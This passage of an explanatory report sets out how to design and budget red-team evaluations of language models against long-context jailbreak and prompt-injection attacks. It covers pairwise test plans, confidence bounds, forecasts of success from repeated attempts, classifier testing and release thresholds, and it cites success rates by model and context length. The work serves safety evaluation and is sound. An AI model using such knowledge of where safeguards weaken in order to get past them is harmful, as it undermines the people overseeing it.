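These levels make 6 × 5 × 3 × 3 × 2 = 540 combinations. With 100 harmful requests for each, the team would need 54,000 runs and about 7.4 billion input tokens. At an assumed $2 per million input tokens, that would cost about $14,700, not counting the model's answers or a judge to score them. A large developer could afford this once, but adding five memory systems as a sixth factor would raise the input cost to about $73,500.

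The choice of levels can hide failures. Length is continuous, but each length in the table is at least four times the previous one, so the plan could miss a failure that occurs only around 250,000 tokens. Such a failure is plausible because attack success can rise and then fall as prompts get longer, as it did on Llama-3.1-70B with essays as filler.

*SoK* (2026) sorts prompt injections into six classes by how attackers construct them. It suggests measuring coverage by the number of classes tried rather than the number of prompts, so 500 paraphrases of one attack would count once. The paper does not test whether this approach finds failures faster.

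### Every pair in 30 combinations

*Pairwise testing* covers every pair of levels at least once without trying every full combination. In the example, at least one run must combine fragment attacks with 512,000 tokens, and at least one must put hostile text in the middle of code. One run can cover several pairs, so the plan needs far fewer than 540 combinations.

Covering every pair of factor settings takes at least 30 combinations, because six attack types and five lengths make 30 pairs, and each combination contains only one of them. If the other factors are arranged carefully, the same 30 combinations cover all the remaining pairs too. At 100 requests per combination, the plan takes 3,000 runs and costs about $820. Three-quarters of that money goes on the six combinations at 512,000 tokens.

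*Practical Combinatorial Testing*, a 2010 guide from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), explains why this works for ordinary software. Most failures depend on one or two factors, and very few depend on many. In a NASA database system, a single factor triggered 67% of the failures, combinations of up to two triggered 93%, and combinations of up to three triggered 98%. Kuhn, Kacker and colleagues (2016) add in *Combinatorial Testing for Cybersecurity and Reliability* that they knew of no failure involving more than six factors.

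How well this pattern holds for language models is uncertain. A program usually fails every time the same conditions arise, while a model may fail in 5% of runs under one set of conditions and 20% under another. A pairwise plan guarantees that at least one test includes each pair, but that test still needs enough runs to show the effect.

NIST offers free software for building these plans. It can exclude combinations that make no sense, which matters here because the factors don't apply equally to all attacks. For example, the attacker usually can't choose where a planted memory will appear in the context.

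### What the 30 combinations leave out

One valid pairwise plan tests fragment attacks in only these five ways:

| Length | Position | Filler | Channel |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | End | Code | User's message |
| 8,000 | Start | Unrelated prose | Tool result |
| 32,000 | Middle | Related prose | User's message |
| 128,000 | End | Code | Tool result |
| 512,000 | Start | Unrelated prose | User's message |

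A model might fail only when the fragments are in the middle of a 512,000-token input. This plan would miss that failure because it never combines that attack type, length and position. There are 90 such combinations, and a 30-run plan can include only a third of them. NIST warns that pairwise testing may miss 10% to 40% of bugs or more.

Covering every triple would take at least 90 combinations, because attack type, position and length alone have 90, and would cost at least $2,450. It is cheaper to cover triples only where the team has a reason to expect trouble. *M$^3$-Test* (2026), a study of models that answer questions about images, points out that the guarantee of a pairwise plan depends on how testers define the factors. If a team treats attack type and position as a single factor with 18 levels, a pairwise plan has to cover all 18 at every length. That also takes 90 combinations,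 but the team doesn't have to cover every triple that involves the filler or the channel.

The table shows a second problem, which is that the position, filler and channel change along with the length between 128,000 and 512,000 tokens. If success jumps between those lengths, length may not be the cause, so the screen can only flag fragment attacks for a closer look. The team would then hold the filler and channel constant and test all five lengths at all three positions, which takes 15 combinations and costs about $410.

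A screen followed by this closer search for two attack types costs about $1,640, or a ninth of the full plan's cost. The team should follow up on attacks that show a large change with length, including a fall, because a fall isn't always a sign of safety.

High coverage alone doesn't show that a plan is good at finding failures. *M$^3$-Test* cites evidence that tests that activate more of a neural network's units don't necessarily find more defects, so it evaluates test sets by the failures they expose. A red team could likewise check whether its 30 combinations would have caught known failures.

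### What no failures in 100 tries means

If an attack succeeds with probability p, the chance of no success in n independent tries is (1 − p)^n. With p at 3% and n at 100, that is about 5%. So a team that sees no successes in 100 tries can be 95% confident only that the true rate is below about 3%. In general, the 95% upper limit after n tries with no success is roughly 3/n.

| Tries without a success | Highest likely rate | Input cost at 1,000 tokens | Input cost at 512,000 tokens |
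|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | $0.20 | $102 |
| 300 | 1% | $0.60 | $307 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | $6 | $3,072 |

A 3% success rate would be alarming in a product with millions of users. The limit also applies only to the conditions tested. If a hundred fragment attacks fail at the start of the input, fragment attacks could still succeed 50% of the time in the middle.

A clean result is still useful evidence against fairly common failures. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates that ruling out a 1% failure rate at the usual standard takes 299 prompts, so AdvBench's 520 are more than enough. A clean result is much weaker evidence about rarer failures. If a developer wants to know whether the rate is one in 1,000 or one in 2,000, a clean result on 520 prompts lowers the odds of the higher rate by only 23%.

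Kaur argues that a better attack can help more than a larger test. In her invented example, an attack breaks unsafe models 90% of the time and safe ones 10% of the time. One failed attempt provides as much evidence of safety as about 4,400 prompts without a failure on a test where failures are as rare as one in 1,000. An attack that breaks safe and unsafe models equally often would provide no evidence, however high its success rate.

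Nobody can be sure which models are safe, but a team can at least check that its attack works on a model known to be weak. If a new filler attack fails even on Gemini 3 Flash, for example, its failure on a stronger model is little evidence that the stronger model is safe.

### Forecasts from repeated attempts

Testers can learn more from 100 requests by trying each one many times. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, studied how success grows with repeated attempts, using earlier jailbreak tests on 159 HarmBench requests. For most of the models, the average success rate after k tries followed a power law:

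−log(average success rate) ≈ a·k^(−b)

Here a and b are constants fitted to each model. When most requests have worked, the left side is close to the share of requests that have not, so that share shrinks slowly as k grows.

This is surprising because the chance that a request with success rate p on each try fails all k tries shrinks exponentially, as (1 − p)^k. The average behaves differently because requests vary in difficulty. The easy ones soon succeed, and the very hard ones keep the average success rate down. The three invented sets of requests in the table all have an average success rate of 1% on one try.

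| Success rate of each request on one try | Not yet successful after 100 tries | After 1,000 | After 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% for every request | 37% | 0.004% | Almost none |
| Spread evenly from 0% to 2% | 43% | 5% | 0.5% |
| 10% for a tenth of requests, 0% for the rest | 90% | 90% | 90% |

A team that knew only the 1% average could not tell these cases apart, even though persistence helps an attacker far more in some than in others. Schaeffer and colleagues therefore estimate how success rates are spread across requests, then calculate how often attacks would succeed with more tries. On artificial data, this method estimated b with about a tenth of the error of fitting the curve directly.

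The forecast is least reliable for the hardest requests, which matter most. If a request never works in 100 tries, its true success rate could be 0.5% or zero, and the method can only estimate it by assuming a particular mathematical shape. The method also assumes that attempts are independent, whereas a real attacker learns from refusals. The power law did not hold for Llama 3 8B, which had no group of very hard requests because every request worked within the available tries.

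*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) forecasts a different quantity, the success rate of the most dangerous request in a large set. Suppose the worst of 100 requests succeeds with probability 10^(−5), and the worst of 1,000 with probability 10^(−4). The method assumes that each tenfold increase in the number of requests multiplies the exponent by the same factor, here 0.8. The worst of 10,000 would then succeed with probability 10^(−3.2), or about once in 1,600 tries, and the worst of 100,000 about once in 360.

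In tests on requests for dangerous chemical and biological information, the team used 900 requests to forecast the worst of 90,000. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value in 86% of cases. Over a wider range of test sizes, this fell to 72%, and 34% of the forecasts were too low. The forecasts are useful, but a factor of ten is a wide margin for deciding whether to release a model.

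The method also relies on the ten most dangerous requests in the sample, so a slightly different sample can change the forecast. It assumes that future requests resemble the tested ones and that attackers don't adapt. Neither method predicts what happens when inputs get longer, so a team would need a separate forecast at each length. The input for sampling 100 answers to each of 100 requests at 512,000 tokens would cost about $1,120 if repeated input cost a tenth of the normal price.

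### Controls at each length

The team needs to give the model harmless tasks of similar difficulty at every length to tell whether an attack failed because the model is safe or because it was confused. Running 100 tasks at each of the five lengths would cost about $140.

The team also has to decide which system it is testing. In July 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 5 handled harmful requests better on claude.ai, where the system prompt contains safety instructions, than through the API with no system prompt. Testing the model without a system prompt would therefore overstate the risk on claude.ai, and it could understate the risk in a product whose agent reads hostile web pages.

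The model and its safety classifiers need testing together as well as separately, because they may not fail independently. If both tend to miss the same requests in the middle of long inputs, more attacks will get past the pair than their separate failure rates suggest. An easy way to measure this is to have the classifiers record their verdicts without blocking anything, so that the log shows what the model did, what the classifiers caught and which attacks got past both. The harmless tasks should go through the classifiers too, to measure false alarms.

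### Results as a curve

The results should show how attack success changes with context length. These invented figures are for one attack on a tool-using agent, with 100 runs at each length.

| Length | Attack succeeded | Refused after taking a harmful step | Harmless tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 4% | 0% | 98% |
| 8,000 | 6% | 1% | 97% |
| 32,000 | 11% | 2% | 95% |
| 128,000 | 18% | 5% | 86% |
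| 512,000 | 12% | 9% | 50% |

The average attack success rate of about 10% hides a rise to 18% at 128,000 tokens. The fall to 12% at the longest length is not reassuring, because the agent could finish only half of the harmless tasks there. Attack success divided by the share of harmless tasks finished rose slightly, from about 21% (18/86) to 24% (12/50). With only 100 runs at each length, the fall from 18% to 12% could be chance, so a report should give the number of runs and the margin of error.

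The third column counts delayed refusals separately, because they are neither clean refusals nor full successes for the attacker.

Readers also need to know how many tries the attacker gets for each reported success rate. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often* reports results from the testing company Gray Swan, which measured prompt injection "across 15 different attacks". The probability of compromise was 94.3% for Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL and 2.3% for Gemini 4 Argon. If the 94.3% is an average, nearly every attack worked. If it is the chance that at least one of the 15 works, each attack would need to succeed only about 17% of the time.

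To compare attack success rates across prompt lengths, a team must use the same requests, judge, scoring rule and number of tries at every length. If it saves money by using ten tries on short prompts and one on long prompts, the results will make long prompts look safer. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, argue that many comparisons of attack success rates fail for reasons like these. *Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models* makes its comparison of search methods fairer by giving each method the same number of queries.

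### Cisco's thresholds

In their Cisco study, Conley and Chang propose three rules for releasing a model. Developers should publish the success rate of each multi-turn strategy, hold the release if the success rate of certain attacks rises by more than 3 percentage points, and review the model by hand if its single-turn and multi-turn rates differ by more than 15 points.

The 15-point rule flagged eight of the 15 models, but it measures the gap between two test results, not how vulnerable a model is. It flagged Nova 2 Lite, which had the lowest multi-turn rate, because its single-turn rate was much higher. It did not flag Claude Opus 4.5, whose multi-turn rate was five times its single-turn rate but only 9 points higher. A model that failed 60% of both tests would not be flagged either. The rule can reasonably prompt a developer to ask why two results differ, but the developer would also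 need a limit on each rate.

A similar rule for length could trigger a review whenever the attack success rate at any length differs from the rate at 1,000 tokens by more than 15 percentage points. With 100 runs at each length, the margin of error on the difference is at most about 14 points, so chance alone would be unlikely to produce a gap of 15.

The 3-point rule is harder to apply. It covers the three most successful prompt techniques and the three content types where attacks work best. Conley and Chang chose 3 points because the largest margin of error for any model's overall single-turn rate was 2.11 points. But comparing two releases combines the error from both, which raises the margin to about 3 points. The margin for a single technique or content type is likely even larger, because each accounts for only some of the 2,006 prompts.

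Suppose one technique has 200 prompts and succeeds 30% of the time. If each release gets a fresh sample of prompts, the measured rate has about a one-in-four chance of rising by more than 3 points even when the model hasn't changed. With six such checks, most releases would trigger at least one false alarm. Reusing the same prompts would reduce the noise, and so would running each prompt several times.

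### Retesting after a change

A team has reason to repeat the tests whenever it changes the model version, the classifier, the system prompt, the memory system or the rule for when the agent summarises its history, because any of these can change the results. Repeating the whole screen for each small change would be wasteful, so the team also needs a smaller set of tests for routine use.

*Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) suggests building that set from red-team findings. Testers first search freely for failures, then turn some of the successful attacks into repeatable tests. For long-context attacks, each saved test should include the full input or history, because the same hostile sentence may fail in a different context. Running each test at a few shorter and longer lengths would show whether a fix removed the failure or only moved it to longer inputs,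 which is what happened when Claude 2.0 was trained against the many-shot attack.

Saved tests become less informative as developers train against them, so some developers update theirs. In June 2026, Anthropic said it had changed its multi-turn tests on tracking and surveillance to keep up with new threats. After changing its tests, a developer should run both the old and new models on the new tests. Otherwise it can't tell whether a different score comes from the model or the tests.

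### What system cards and official guidance specify

Developers' system cards now cover more than single prompts. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 summarises single-turn, multi-turn and agent tests. Anthropic tested coding and computer-use agents without the extra safeguards it uses in production. In the multi-turn tests, the model did better than Claude Opus 5 on biological weapons but worse on surveillance and influence operations. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) has separate sections on jailbreaks and prompt injection, and on mental health tests with simulated users.

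These categories don't tell a reader how long the inputs were. A multi-turn test could use 2,000 tokens or 200,000, and an agent test could end after three tool calls or 300. A developer could report the shortest, median and longest input for each test, alongside the maximum the product accepts. This would take one line per test and reveal nothing useful to an attacker.

Developers have also been uneven in disclosing how their models handle repeated attempts. VentureBeat found that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 card gave prompt injection scores but did not break them down by type of agent or show how they changed with repeated attempts. Google's Gemini 3 card described improvements over earlier models without giving absolute success rates for either.

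Developers seem to recognise the weakness of short tests. Kumari writes in *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* that Anthropic argued in a November 2026 paper that single-prompt tests and refusal rates may not show how models behave in real use. Anthropic called for tests that follow a conversation as it develops. These would catch more multi-turn attacks, but a ten-turn conversation can still be very short.

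Official guidance leaves most of these choices to developers. Conley and Chang note that NIST's AI Risk Management Framework and its companion profile for generative AI call for adversarial testing. From December 2027, Article 15 of the EU's AI Act requires robustness and cybersecurity tests for high-risk systems. As Conley and Chang read them, none of these documents specifies whether to test single prompts or conversations, how to break down the results, or how to mark results that are based on too few tests.

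On that reading, a developer could test only short prompts and still meet the requirement for adversarial testing. NIST's Combinatorial Coverage Measurement program could help make the requirement more precise. It calculates how many pairs or triples of levels a set of tests covers, even if the testers never planned for coverage. A regulator could ask for that figure with input length as one of the factors, and a developer who had tested only short prompts would have to report a low figure.
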